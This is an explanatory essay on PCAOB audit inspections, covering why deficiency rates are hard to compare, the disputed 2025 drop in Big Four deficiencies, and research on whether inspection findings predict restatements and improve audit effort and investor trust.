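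Inspection results depend on how much of each file inspectors read, as well as on risk-based selection, because a deficiency in an unread part does not count. If each area of an audit had an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a serious deficiency, inspectors who read three areas would fault 14 per cent of audits, and inspectors who read six would fault 26 per cent of the same audits. Results also depend on which areas inspectors choose. In 2024 they found deficiencies in 10 per cent of the less usual areas they looked at, such as accruals and ordinary expenses, so a year in which they read more of these and less about difficult estimates could well produce a lower deficiency rate.

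The published rate could be too high or too low as a measure of a firm's whole practice. Inspecting risky clients and difficult areas tends to push it up, reading only part of the file pushes it down, and nobody outside the regulator can work out which effect is larger.

Changes in which audits and firms are inspected also complicate comparisons over time. In 2024 the PCAOB selected more audits at annually inspected firms because of heightened risks in certain industries, and it focused particularly on regional banks and companies whose property-related assets might have lost value. Most small firms are not inspected every year. Even the group of eight US firms outside the global networks that are inspected annually lost one member, B F Borgers, and gained another between 2023 and 2024. The group's deficiency rate then fell from 52 per cent in 2024 to 18 per cent in 2025.

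Both regulators and the profession warn readers about this. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which presents the public company audit profession's position, cautions that results may not represent a firm's audits overall and may not be comparable from year to year. It also treats the latest fall in deficiency rates as a sign of meaningful progress. The caution is right, but it applies equally to improved results.

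### Better audits or softer grading?

On 13 August 2026, the PCAOB released its 2025 inspection results for the six largest firms. George Kramer, a lawyer who had worked in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel for 12 years, argued in a September post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the Big Four's results were implausibly good. He suspected that the new Board, or the SEC, which oversees it, had removed findings that the inspectors wanted to publish, but he acknowledged that any explanation was speculative because the process is confidential.

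The table shows how many of each firm's audits were in Part I.A, out of those inspected, and the date on the firm's latest report. Some of the counts are calculated from published percentages.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Date of 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 | 9 of 63 | 3 of 64 | 21 May 2026 |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 | 13 of 64 | 8 of 64 | 21 May 2026 |
| PwC | 10 of 57 | 10 of 64 | 6 of 64 | 12 June 2026 |
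| EY | 22 of 59 | 18 of 64 | 3 of 64 | 22 July 2026 |

EY's rate went from 37 per cent to 28 and then to 5. Kramer puts the odds of this last drop happening by chance at 1 in 6,000, and the odds for the Big Four as a whole at 1 in 14,000. Kramer had the AI model Claude do the calculations and then checked them. These are the odds of seeing so large a drop if nothing had changed, and they treat the audits as random samples. EY also stands out partly because it improved the most of the four. Even with these caveats, chance is an implausible explanation for a fall from 18 audits to three. But the calculation cannot distinguish between better auditing, easier selections and softer grading.

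Kramer also compares the result with the trend. Extending the line from 2022 would have given the Big Four a rate of about 17 per cent in 2025, or 14 per cent if one ignores 2022. One would expect progress to slow as the rate approached zero, but it sped up. This argument depends on starting the line at the peak of 26 per cent. In 2020 the Big Four's rate was 12 per cent, and inspectors faulted only two of Deloitte's 53 audits, or 4 per cent. The 2025 rate of 8 per cent is still the lowest in the period since 2020, but it is less astonishing when compared with the 2020 rate.

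A year earlier, all four reports were dated 26 February 2025. This time their dates were spread over nine weeks, with EY's last. Kramer suggests that a firm may have caused the delay by contesting its findings before the Board or the SEC. The PCAOB would normally publish a redacted report during an SEC review, and none appeared, so Kramer thinks the Board is more likely to have intervened.

The dates only partly fit this theory. EY had the latest report and the biggest improvement. But Deloitte, whose report was among the first, ended up with the same 5 per cent as EY, and PwC, whose report came three weeks after the first two, had the smallest fall in the number of deficient audits. A report could also be late because the firm objected at length and lost.

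The political setting makes the suspicion reasonable. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2025 that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC replaced all but one of the Board's members. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July 2025. According to Canadian Accountant, the PCAOB's budget then fell by nine per cent and its staff by about five per cent. Kramer adds that the new chairman, the chairman's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and that neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has said whether these three stood aside from decisions about EY's report.

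Enforcement weakened. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) reports that the Board completed 28 cases over audit work in 2025 before Williams left, and five in the rest of the year. But different staff handle inspections, and a Board that punishes fewer auditors might still grade their files as before.

### The case for real improvement

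The Big Four's rate began falling before the new Board existed. It dropped from 26 to 20 per cent in the 2024 inspections, whose results were published while Williams was still in charge. PCAOB staff linked that drop to steps the larger firms had taken, many of them in 2023. Firms had required teams to work together in person for part of the week, trained junior staff more, strengthened the central offices that advise on difficult audits, and tightened supervision. Changes made during 2023 could have affected only some of the audits inspected in 2024 but nearly all of those inspected in 2025, so a bigger improvement in the second year would not be surprising.

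EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, Ho and Flook report. The firm has an interest in this explanation, and the spending doesn't prove that its audits got better. Still, EY had the most room to improve, since its rate had been the highest of the four in both 2023 and 2024.

The early results matter more. Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reports that George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, said in September 2025 that preliminary data showed fewer serious deficiencies at the six largest firms. He attributed this to the firms' efforts. By December, people familiar with the inspections expected EY's rate of serious deficiencies to be 9 per cent or less. Both the September data and the December estimate came before Logothetis became chairman in February 2026.

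These dates limit how much a late intervention could explain. If EY had repeated its nine-point improvement of the year before, inspectors would have faulted about 12 of its 64 audits. The December figure implies that they faulted six at most, and the final report listed three. So even if the Board or the SEC removed findings in 2026, they probably cut no more than three audits from EY's total, and most of the drop beyond the previous year's trend had happened earlier.

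The remaining possibility is that the inspectors became more reluctant to write up borderline cases, without anybody telling them to. They did much of their work in the spring and summer of 2025, while Congress was considering whether to abolish their employer and the SEC was removing its chair. Botic's early data could not show such a change, because it consisted of the inspectors' own findings.

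Results for other auditors are easier to explain by real changes at American firms than by a general instruction to be lenient. If the PCAOB had been lenient only with its most powerful firms, smaller American firms should not have improved so much, yet the deficiency rate at those inspected every three years fell from 53 to 32 per cent. If it had been lenient with everyone, the rate at foreign members of the global networks should also have fallen, but it rose slightly, from 24 to 26 per cent. BDO and Grant Thornton, the other two of the six largest US firms, improved but still had deficiencies in about a third of their inspected audits. The regulator also found fault with 66 per cent of the audits of brokerage firms it inspected in 2025, down from more than 75 per cent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). However, the mix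 of audits changed in each group, and softer grading may have contributed to the improvements.

British results offer a little more support. The FRC's figure for its largest six firms rose by 12 points in 2024/25, and the FRC does not answer to the SEC. On balance, some of the American improvement is probably real, but Logothetis has not claimed to know how much. Jha reports that in October 2026 the chairman said the PCAOB was still working to identify the factors behind the results.

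### What the grades leave undetermined

Suppose that a quarter of the Big Four's audits were inadequate in 2024 and that inspectors listed four-fifths of those in Part I.A. The published rate would be 20 per cent. If it fell to 8 per cent the following year, the share of inadequate audits might have fallen to a tenth, with inspectors as strict as before. Alternatively, a quarter might still have been inadequate, with inspectors listing only about a third of them. Smaller falls in both the share inadequate and the share listed could also produce the 8 per cent rate.

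The same doubt applies when the rate rises. The Big Four's rate rose from 16 to 26 per cent in 2022, Williams's first year as chair. PCAOB staff describe rising deficiency rates as a decline in audit quality coming out of the pandemic, but a firm could as easily blame a stricter regulator.

A change in how inspectors classify deficiencies can by itself greatly change the Part I.A rate. In 2024 inspectors found at least one deficiency of some kind in 76 per cent of randomly selected audits, up from 67 per cent in 2023. Over the same period, the share they expected to put in Part I.A fell from 39 to 19 per cent. Auditors may have been making more small mistakes and fewer serious ones, or inspectors may have changed which mistakes they classified as serious. This happened under the old Board, so the difficulty of interpreting the rate does not depend on anyone's politics.

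Kramer points out that a company's audit committee can ask its auditor what changed between the draft inspection report and the published one, because the law does not stop firms from telling them, and that Congress could probably demand the same information. The answers would show whether the Board or the SEC had removed findings, but not whether inspectors had raised fewer in the first place. To test that, the PCAOB could mix files from 2023 with recent ones, hide the original grades, and have inspectors grade them all. The work in the 2023 files has not changed, so if they received better grades than before, the grading must have changed.

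Even that experiment would only show whether inspectors had kept to the same standard. They might be consistently strict about things that have little to do with whether accounts are right. Checking this requires comparing grades with what later happened to the accounts, and one year's inspections provide very little to compare. The Center for Audit Quality says only one of the 312 audits reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a restatement.

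## Whether inspection findings track wrong accounts

Researchers pool many years of inspections because they can't make a comparison from a single restatement. If findings track wrong accounts, companies whose audits were faulted should later correct their accounts more often than companies whose audits passed. Daniel Aobdia, an accounting researcher, tested this with confidential PCAOB records that name each inspected company and show whether inspectors faulted its audit.

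### Aobdia's test on 3,997 audits

Aobdia's working paper, *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, covers 3,997 inspected audits of accounts for 2003 to 2012. Inspectors recorded a Part I finding, the equivalent of today's Part I.A deficiency, in 27 per cent of them. Companies eventually restated 11 per cent of the accounts. They restated 15 per cent where inspectors had a finding and 10 per cent where there was none.

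Chance is unlikely to produce that gap in so large a sample, but the gap is small. The rounded percentages imply about 160 restatements after a finding and 290 after a clean inspection, so nearly two-thirds of the restatements followed a clean inspection. Some of the errors were presumably in parts of the file that the inspectors did not read.

Companies that restate may differ from others in ways that make them harder to audit, so Aobdia adjusted for size, debt, growth, foreign business, weak internal controls and several other characteristics, including whether a Big Four firm did the audit. After these adjustments, a finding was 11 percentage points more likely where the company restated, and 7 points more likely where it reported a profit just above zero, which can mean that managers turned a small loss into a small profit.

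The largest difference, 16 points, was for audits in which the auditor expressed substantial doubt that the company could stay in business, but the company did not go bankrupt in the following year. Researchers had often treated such warnings as a sign of a tough auditor. Aobdia suspects that some auditors use the warning as a disclaimer and do less work because it lowers their risk of being sued. A failing company's poor records could also make the audit harder to do well.

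The working paper also reports that public measures of audit quality together explain only 6 to 15 per cent of findings, and "explain" has an unusual meaning here. Suppose somebody picks one audit with a finding and one without, and a statistical model has to guess which is which. The model's chance of guessing correctly is called the AUC (area under the curve). It is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect model. Using five public measures, restatements among them, the model scored 0.576. Aobdia then calculated how far that is along the way from guessing to perfection:

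(0.576 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.15

The lower figure is the gain from adding the five measures to a model that already includes the company's other characteristics. They raised the model's AUC from 0.586 to 0.613, an increase equal to 5 or 6 per cent of the distance from 0.5 to 1. An outsider with public data can therefore barely tell which audits the inspectors faulted. This could be because the public measures depend on the company's reporting as well as the auditor's work, or because inspectors who read only part of a file miss some bad audits.

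The published version, *Do practitioner assessments agree with academic proxies for audit quality?* (Aobdia, 2019), adds the results of audit firms' internal inspections. It compares fifteen academic measures with the results of both PCAOB and internal inspections. Three measures (restatements, profits just above zero, and audit fees) were associated with both, seven with only one, and five with neither. The link with restatements therefore doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the PCAOB's inspectors, since the firms' own reviewers also tended to criticise audits of accounts that turned out to be wrong.

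### The chance of a restatement after a finding

Aobdia's 11 points describe how much more likely a finding is when there is a restatement. An investor who hears of a finding wants to know the chance of a restatement given that finding. Bayes' theorem converts the first kind of probability into the second.

As an illustration, take 1,000 inspected audits, and suppose that companies restate the accounts in 100 of them and that inspectors have findings in 270. Let *f* be the share of audits with a finding among the 900 whose accounts stand. Among the 100 with restated accounts, the share is *f* + 0.11. The two groups together must produce the 270 findings:

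900*f* + 100(*f* + 0.11) = 270

This gives *f* = 0.259, so inspectors fault about 26 per cent of the audits whose accounts stand and 37 per cent of the others.

| | Accounts restated | Accounts not restated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding** | 37 | 233 | 270 |
| **No finding** | 63 | 667 | 730 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The chance of a restatement is 14 per cent (37 in 270) after a finding and 9 per cent (63 in 730) after a clean inspection. Both are close to the rates in Aobdia's sample, where restatements were slightly more common. An investor who put the chance at 10 per cent before the inspection should change that estimate by only a few points either way.

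Dyck and colleagues estimate, however, that restatements reveal only about a third of misreporting. If that held here, 300 of the 1,000 accounts would be wrong, and if wrong accounts were equally likely to be discovered whatever the inspection result, every number in the restated column would triple. Then 41 per cent of accounts would be wrong after a finding and 26 per cent after a clean inspection. Accounts would still be about 1.6 times as likely to be wrong after a finding, but the gap would be 15 percentage points instead of 5, and a clean inspection would be much less reassuring.

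### Reports on whole firms

Researchers without access to the PCAOB's records can't see which companies it inspected, so they compare audit firms. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, Zhang and Gunny asked whether firms with worse inspection reports had clients with worse accounts in the period inspected. Among firms inspected every three years, clients of those with seriously deficient reports were more likely to restate their accounts and had more abnormal accruals, meaning unusually large differences between reported profit and cash received. Clients of firms with merely deficient reports also had more abnormal accruals, but the abstract mentions no increase in restatements for them.

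For firms inspected annually, the results conflicted, and Zhang and Gunny concluded that the reports did not distinguish good auditing from bad. These firms audit most of the market by value, so this negative result matters more to the typical investor. It doesn't contradict Aobdia, though. Big Four firms performed nearly two-thirds of the audits in Aobdia's sample, and comparing individual audits can reveal a link that disappears when a firm with hundreds of clients is judged by a few dozen inspections.

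An earlier version of *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* applied similar tests to the old peer reviews and found no evidence that their opinions distinguished good auditors from bad. Hilary and Lennox (2005), however, found that firms gained clients after a clean peer review and lost them after a modified or adverse one, which suggested that the opinions gave clients credible information. Both results can be right, because clients may act on an opinion they trust even if it is a poor guide to errors. The accounts show more reliably than clients' choices whether reviewers identify auditors who miss errors.

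### One restatement in 312 audits

The Center for Audit Quality's figure of one restatement in 312 audits covers only the six largest firms. The counts in Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* confirm this. The figure excludes 468 of the 780 audits inspected in 2025, including all those at small firms, where deficiencies are more common.

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C.* (2026) describes the one restatement. A health care company planned to sell some of its businesses and recorded the loss it expected to make. For certain groups of assets, it had valued some items at less than zero or recorded a loss larger than the group's value in the accounts, which accounting rules do not allow. BDO's auditors did not notice. After the inspectors raised the matter, the company reviewed it, found a material misstatement and restated its accounts.

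The PCAOB classes an audit this way only if the restatement resulted from the inspection. If a company restates for an unrelated reason, the audit goes into a different category. Inspections therefore exposed wrong accounts in one of the 312 audits, but the total number with wrong accounts could be much higher.

Two longer series give similar results. Teitelbaum (2024), in *Do PCAOB Inspection Deficiencies Signal a Firm’s Audit Quality?*, counted "Big R" restatements that resulted from inspections of the US firms that are inspected every year. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, used a commercial database of inspection reports.

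| Series | Deficient audits | Restatements resulting from inspections | Restatements per 100 deficient audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six largest US firms, 2025 | 39 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Teitelbaum, 2009–2022 | 1,451 | 37 | 2.5 |
| Doxey and colleagues, 2004–2021 | 4,412 | 233 | 5.3 |

Teitelbaum, who works for the Center for Audit Quality, concludes that inspections confirm the large firms' opinions 99 per cent of the time. That conclusion is too strong, because inspectors don't have access to the company's books and so can't confirm an opinion just by failing to overturn it.

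### Disputed judgements or missing work

These figures may mean that many findings are disagreements about how much work was enough. In a 2025 speech, a PCAOB board member said that some deficiencies may reflect differences over the auditor's judgement, on which "reasonable minds can disagree". Doxey and colleagues, one of whom holds a professorship named after and supported by EY, make a fuller case for this reading. They argue that an audit exists to establish whether accounts are materially right, so auditors should be judged mainly by how often their opinions are right. They add that if auditors were regularly missing material errors, inspections that concentrate on risky audits should keep exposing them. They also cite a study of 6,702 cases in which the SEC wrote to a company with questions about its filings. Only 211 restatements seemed related to those letters.

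The other reading is that the auditor left out necessary work and the accounts happened to be right anyway. Erica Williams took this view as the PCAOB's chair. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chair Williams Criticizes Restatements as Indicator of Audit Quality* quotes her as saying that management's own controls may have produced correct accounts "despite the auditor’s lack of diligence".

Doxey and colleagues consider an extreme version of this objection, in which an auditor does no work and signs a correct opinion. They reply that people object to this auditor because they fear inaccuracy, since the auditor would have missed any error. The reply is correct but incomplete. If 5 per cent of clients' draft accounts were materially wrong, an auditor who did nothing would have a 60 per cent chance of getting ten opinions in a row right (0.95 to the tenth power), so somebody has to look at the work to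 catch that auditor soon.

Their experiment with company directors has a related weakness. Seventeen audit committee members chose between invented audit teams and gave the most weight to accuracy, narrowly ahead of good communication. Each team's description included how many of its last ten opinions had been accurate, but in practice directors know only which opinions somebody has shown to be wrong.

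Restatement counts can't easily show which of the two readings is right. Suppose the inspectors were right about all 39 deficient audits at the six largest firms, and in each one the auditor had left an important area completely unchecked. The accounts would then be wrong only as often as the managers had got that area wrong. If they did so 5 per cent of the time, about two of the 39 sets of accounts would be wrong, and the companies would restate them only if somebody found the errors. One restatement is consistent with that, and also with most of the findings being quibbles.

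The firms' follow-up work provides some further evidence. After a finding, a firm may carry out the missing procedures, and if they reveal no error, the accounts were probably right in that area. Such results make it unlikely that a large share of deficient audits missed material errors. But the firm does this work after signing the opinion and has reason to hope that it finds nothing. The PCAOB may check whether this work was adequate, but only for a sample of cases.

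The text of the findings is more informative than the count. Several of the ten deficient audits in BDO's report had gaps that are hard to describe as differences of opinion. At one health care company, the auditors relied on payroll data to test revenue without checking that the data were accurate. At another company, whose survival was in doubt, they accepted the managers' plans for staying in business but did nothing to evaluate the underlying forecast beyond learning how the company had prepared it. Other findings are more debatable. On the valuation of one client's investment, the auditors questioned managers about forecast spending and compared some of the assumptions with later forecasts, but the inspectors thought this was too little.

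BDO had one of the highest deficiency rates among the six firms, so its findings may be more basic than those at Deloitte, for example. The inspectors also wrote the descriptions after rejecting the firm's defence. Even so, missing work seems to account for a good part of the findings, and it sometimes has consequences. Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, in *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, used PCAOB data to study companies that restated their accounts without first disclosing the weak controls behind the error. A significant reason for the non-disclosure was that the auditor had failed to identify which controls it needed to evaluate.

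### The complaint about severity

In the 2025 speech, the board member complained mainly that inspection reports have no severity ratings, so investors can't tell a serious failure from a disagreement over judgement. The reports do roughly sort the audits in Part I.A into those with an incorrect opinion, those with several deficiencies and those with one, and they generally list the more significant cases first within each group. BDO had one, four and five audits in these groups, respectively. But the number of deficiencies is a poor measure of their seriousness, because a single untested figure may be the largest in the accounts.

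Teitelbaum proposes separating failures in audit procedures from findings that the company broke an accounting rule. In a study Teitelbaum cites, audit firms inspected annually earned higher fees after procedural findings and lower fees after findings about accounting rules. Clients apparently saw procedural findings as regulatory compliance issues and accounting findings as signs of a bad auditor. Their reaction is weak evidence of how serious the findings are, though, because a client whose accounts have not been corrected cannot know whether the skipped procedure would have found something.

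Zhang and Gunny's results are better evidence that severity matters, because the association with restatements appeared for seriously deficient reports. If the PCAOB published a rating for each audit, as its staff have proposed, researchers could test whether severity also matters for individual audits. At present, an audit with a trivial shortfall just over the threshold counts the same as one in which the auditor did almost nothing, and averaging them may hide a strong link between serious deficiencies and restatements.

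### How far restatements can be trusted as a test

Restatements are a flawed test for several reasons besides hidden errors. First, inspections cause some of them. Aobdia counted every restatement for accounting or fraud reasons, which would include the ones that inspections caused. Inspections led to restatements in about 2.5 per cent of deficient audits in Teitelbaum's series and about 5 per cent in Doxey and colleagues' series. The gap in Aobdia's sample, between 15 and 10 per cent, is only 5 points. The series cover different firms and years, so one can't simply subtract these rates from the gap, but inspections may have produced a large part of it.

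The inspectors were still right in those cases, because the accounts were wrong. But the comparison with accounts that passed inspection is skewed, because the auditor and the company recheck a figure only when inspectors dispute it. Some of the accounts that passed might also have turned out to need correcting if someone had rechecked them.

Inspectors may also select an audit because the company has already announced a restatement, and then examine the account that was wrong. Aobdia tried to correct for selection by first estimating each audit's chance of inspection, using 55,736 audits. The estimate relied on two categories of company, which Aobdia had to keep secret, that the PCAOB inspected less often for reasons unrelated to risk. Inspection findings were still linked to restatements after this correction. However, the correction does not account for what inspectors already knew about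 an audit when they opened it.

That knowledge could affect their judgement of the work, and in principle it should to some extent. Suppose 10 per cent of auditors are negligent, and negligent ones miss a material error in 30 per cent of audits and careful ones in 10 per cent. Out of 100 audits, the negligent auditors miss three errors and the careful ones miss nine. Someone who learns only that an auditor missed an error should therefore raise the probability of negligence from 10 per cent to 25, and raising it further would be outcome bias.

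Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, compared people's reactions to a bad outcome with what Bayes' theorem implied from each person's own prior beliefs. People overreacted when the correct probability of negligence was fairly low and underreacted when it was high. According to *Judging Auditor Negligence*, they overreacted when the probability was below 40 per cent. In the illustration above, inspectors faulted about 37 per cent of the restated audits, just below that level. If they resembled these subjects, knowing about the restatement would tend to make them slightly too harsh.

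Professional experience may reduce the bias that comes from knowing the outcome. Duh and Lin (2010), in *Outcome Knowledge, Experience, and Judges’ Evaluation of Audit Quality*, ran an experiment with judges in Taiwan. Judges who knew the outcome rated the audit significantly lower, but the effect was smaller among more experienced judges. PCAOB inspectors are experienced former auditors, so they may be less biased than most people, though neither experiment tested inspectors.

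Restatements triggered by inspections, inspectors' prior knowledge and outcome bias all make findings look more closely related to wrong accounts than they are. Undiscovered errors make the relationship look weaker. Nobody has measured all of these effects together, so the true relationship could be somewhat stronger or weaker than in Aobdia's figures.

### Whether a second reviewer would agree

A finding would also be a weak guide to wrong accounts if it depended heavily on which inspector reviewed the file. The direct test is to have two inspectors grade the same file independently, but no published study appears to have done this with PCAOB inspectors.

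The result would need careful reading. If two inspectors each faulted 27 per cent of files at random, they would both fault 7 per cent and both pass 53 per cent, and so agree on about 61 per cent of files by luck. Statisticians therefore use Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds luck. If the inspectors agreed on 80 per cent of files, kappa would be

(0.80 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.49

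or about half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Four out of five sounds much better than that.

Aobdia's comparison with internal inspections is the nearest substitute for a study of whether two reviewers agree. It shows that PCAOB inspectors and firms' own reviewers criticise audits with some of the same characteristics, but two reviewers could both be harder on restated accounts and still disagree about most individual files. Downey, Boland and Bedard, in *The Role of Engagement Characteristics in Internal Quality Reviews and PCAOB Inspections*, also used both kinds of review, for the parts of US companies' audits that foreign firms perform. They studied which characteristics of an audit influence whether it is selected for review and what the review finds, not whether two reviewers agree.

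PCAOB inspectors sometimes compare a firm's internal review with their own findings on the same audit, so the regulator already has some of the paired reviews that a study would need. These would not be typical audits, however. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that audit teams can often predict which audits their firm will review, and put extra effort into them. Both reviewers would pass many of these files easily, so their agreement would be little evidence of whether they agree on borderline files. A better test would give two PCAOB teams the same randomly chosen file, without telling either team what the other had found or whether the company had since restated its accounts.

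## Studies of whether PCAOB inspections raised audit quality

The prospect of inspection might make auditors more careful with all the accounts they audit, even if a finding is only a weak sign that one set is wrong. The published deficiency rate can't show whether it does, because changes in the rate may reflect changes in inspectors' grading as well as in auditing, a possibility raised in the CLS Blue Sky Blog post on the Big Four. Researchers have therefore looked for effects in auditors' hours and opinions, their clients' accounts and investors' reactions.

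Studies of PCAOB inspections have to separate the effect of inspection from other changes in the same period. After 2002, companies faced new rules on internal controls, executives had to certify the accounts, and Enron's failure was still recent, so audits might have improved even without inspections. A common solution is a difference-in-differences comparison, which takes the change among the auditors or clients affected by inspection and subtracts the change among others over the same period. If audit hours rise by 12 per cent on inspected audits and by 3 per cent on the rest, the estimated effect is 9 percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without inspection.

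### Hours and restatements after an inspection

Aobdia (2018), in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, followed individual audits before and after inspectors read them. According to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018), an account of the research from Aobdia's business school, the data cover inspections from 2003 to 2013, including client names, and the hours that audit teams at the eight largest firms worked from 2008 to 2013, broken down by seniority. Aobdia did the research during two years at the PCAOB, which checked the results for confidential details but could not stop their publication.

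In the year after a Part I finding, the audit team's hours rose by 9 per cent compared with uninspected audits, and partners' hours by 20 per cent. Two years after the finding, the client had fewer restatements. Hours also rose on uninspected audits if the same partner or office had received a finding on another audit. Reporting quality improved most where the PCAOB had also criticised the firm's quality control system, perhaps because fixing a firm-wide problem helps every audit.

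After a clean inspection, by contrast, audit quality fell the next year, and hours fell two years after the inspection. Aobdia concludes that auditors and clients in several cases "gravitate toward" the level at which inspectors record a finding. A team that falls short of that level has to do more, while a team that passes comfortably learns that it could have done less and knows that the PCAOB is less likely to pick the same audit next year. The client, who can't see the quality of the work, may not pay for the extra hours. Auditors who specialised in the client's industry did not cut back after passing. Aobdia's explanation, reported in Kellogg Insight, is that clients hire specialists because they expect better work. Aobdia and Petacchi found a similar pattern in firms' internal inspections, with some improvement in clients' reporting in the year of the inspection and less effort after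 a good rating.

Seventy-two per cent of inspections were clean. Each of the largest firms had about 1,000 audits a year, of which the PCAOB inspected about 50. If all the audits are the same size and 14 of the 50 receive a finding, a 9 per cent rise in hours on those 14 adds as many hours as 1.26 audits. A 3.5 per cent fall on the 36 that pass would cancel this out. But the other 950 audits would need to gain only 0.13 per cent each to add the same number of hours. Whether inspection increases a firm's total effort therefore depends mostly on how much it changes effort on the audits that inspectors don't open. Aobdia believes the net effect was positive.

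The main weakness is that the PCAOB did not assign findings at random. A team does better work in some years than in others, because of illness, turnover or a difficult client. Suppose a team normally spends 1,000 hours on an audit. Inspectors are more likely to fault its work in a year when it spent 930 hours than in a year when it spent 1,030. If the team returns to 1,000 hours the following year, its hours will have risen by 8 per cent after a finding or fallen by 3 per cent after a pass, although the inspection changed nothing. This is called regression to the mean, and comparing with uninspected audits does not remove it, because those audits are a mixture of good and bad years.

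Regression to the mean does not easily explain some of Aobdia's results. It should reduce hours in the first year after a clean inspection, but they fell only in the second. It should also affect industry specialists as much as other auditors, but specialists were affected less. The first-year fall in quality does fit regression to the mean. It is slightly harder to reconcile with the theory that teams relaxed, because quality fell before hours did, though teams may have worked the same hours with less care.

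Aobdia takes the increase in partners' hours as evidence that findings concern "more than just documentation", since junior staff could handle paperwork. That is plausible, though a partner who expects inspectors to return might also spend more time reviewing the file. The fall in restatements is better evidence of improvement, but an inspection can itself cause a company to restate, which leaves one fewer error to correct later even if the auditor works no better than before.

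### Opinions on internal controls

Looking at whole firms avoids part of this problem. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) examines auditors' opinions on clients' internal controls, which US law requires at companies with more than $75 million of publicly traded shares. An adverse opinion means the controls have a material weakness. Between 2005 and 2009, adverse opinions became rarer, while auditors gave more clean opinions to companies whose accounts turned out to be misstated. The SEC suspected auditors were missing weaknesses, and in 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on whether firms had enough evidence for their opinions on controls.

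Inspectors found more wrong at some firms than at others, and in some years than in others, and DeFond and Lennox used both kinds of variation. In simplified form, their model is

adverse opinions = firm effect + year effect + *β* × deficiency rate

The firm effect removes lasting differences between audit firms, such as the kind of client they attract. The year effect removes changes that affected all firms at once, such as a recession. *β* is the remaining association between a firm's deficiency rate in internal control audits and how readily it later gives adverse opinions. Suppose the deficiency rate rises by 20 percentage points at firm A and by 5 at firm B, and adverse opinions then go from 3 to 6 per cent of clients at A and from 3 to 4 per cent at B. The extra 15-point rise in deficiencies at A is associated with an extra 2-point rise in adverse opinions.

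Firms with higher deficiency rates responded by issuing more adverse opinions, including more to clients whose accounts were misstated at the time, the clients most likely to deserve one. Their audit fees also rose, which is consistent with firms doing costly extra work.

This is some of the best evidence that inspections improve audits, partly because the change went against the auditors' interests. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* explains in its introduction that clients are more likely to dismiss auditors who issue adverse opinions or charge higher fees. Auditors who thought the findings were quibbles could have added documentation to the file without changing their opinions.

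However, the same result could arise if auditors had become more suspicious of every client, because they would then also give more adverse opinions to those with misstated accounts. To show that auditors had become better at telling good controls from bad, one would want to know how many of the new adverse opinions were undeserved. That is difficult because a company can have weak controls and still produce correct accounts. A firm's deficiency rate may also partly reflect which clients the inspectors chose, since the PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects for their risk.

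According to the paper's introduction, earlier academic research had generally found little evidence that inspections improved US audits. DeFond and Lennox themselves had reported in 2011 that audit quality improved after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act because small, low-quality firms stopped auditing listed companies. A study that compares each firm with its own earlier work would miss that kind of improvement, since the firms that left have no later work to compare.

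### How investors responded to profits

Gipper and colleagues asked whether investors trusted companies' accounts more after the PCAOB began inspecting the auditors. They measured trust indirectly, by how far a company's share price moved when its announced profits differed from analysts' forecasts. The movement per unit of surprise, called the earnings response coefficient, should be larger when investors believe the figures.

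A simple model shows why. Let *V* be the variance of the true surprise in a company's profits, and *N* the variance of the error that investors expect in the reported figure. A rational investor gives the reported surprise a weight of

*w* = *V* / (*V* + *N*)

If *N* equals *V*, the weight is one half, and the price moves half as far as it would if the figure were perfectly reliable. Halving *N* raises the weight to two-thirds, so investors react more strongly to both good and bad news.

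The PCAOB introduced its inspections in stages, so researchers could compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with companies whose auditors had not. Large American audit firms had limited inspections in 2003 and full ones in 2004, when the overseas affiliates of the same networks had not yet had either. Gipper and colleagues therefore compared 4,289 companies with American auditors against 579 foreign companies that were listed in the United States but had auditors abroad. The foreign companies were exposed to the same American market and had to follow most of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's other rules at the same time.

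Before inspections, a profit surprise of 1 per cent moved the share price by 3.7 per cent over three days. Afterwards, the same surprise moved it by about 4.4 per cent, an increase of 19.5 per cent relative to the foreign companies. In the simple model, starting from *N* = *V*, investors would have to expect about a third less error variance to react that much more strongly. The effect was not statistically significant when inspectors finished their limited inspections in 2003. It became clearer after the PCAOB published its reports on those inspections, and clearer still after the full inspections of 2004.

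Small American audit firms had their first inspections at different times over three years. A second test could therefore compare clients of inspected auditors with American companies whose auditors were still waiting for an inspection. The sample was much smaller, at 1,338 annual observations, but the response to profits rose by about 28 per cent. Something other than inspections could explain the rise only if it affected small auditors' clients in the same order as their auditors were inspected.

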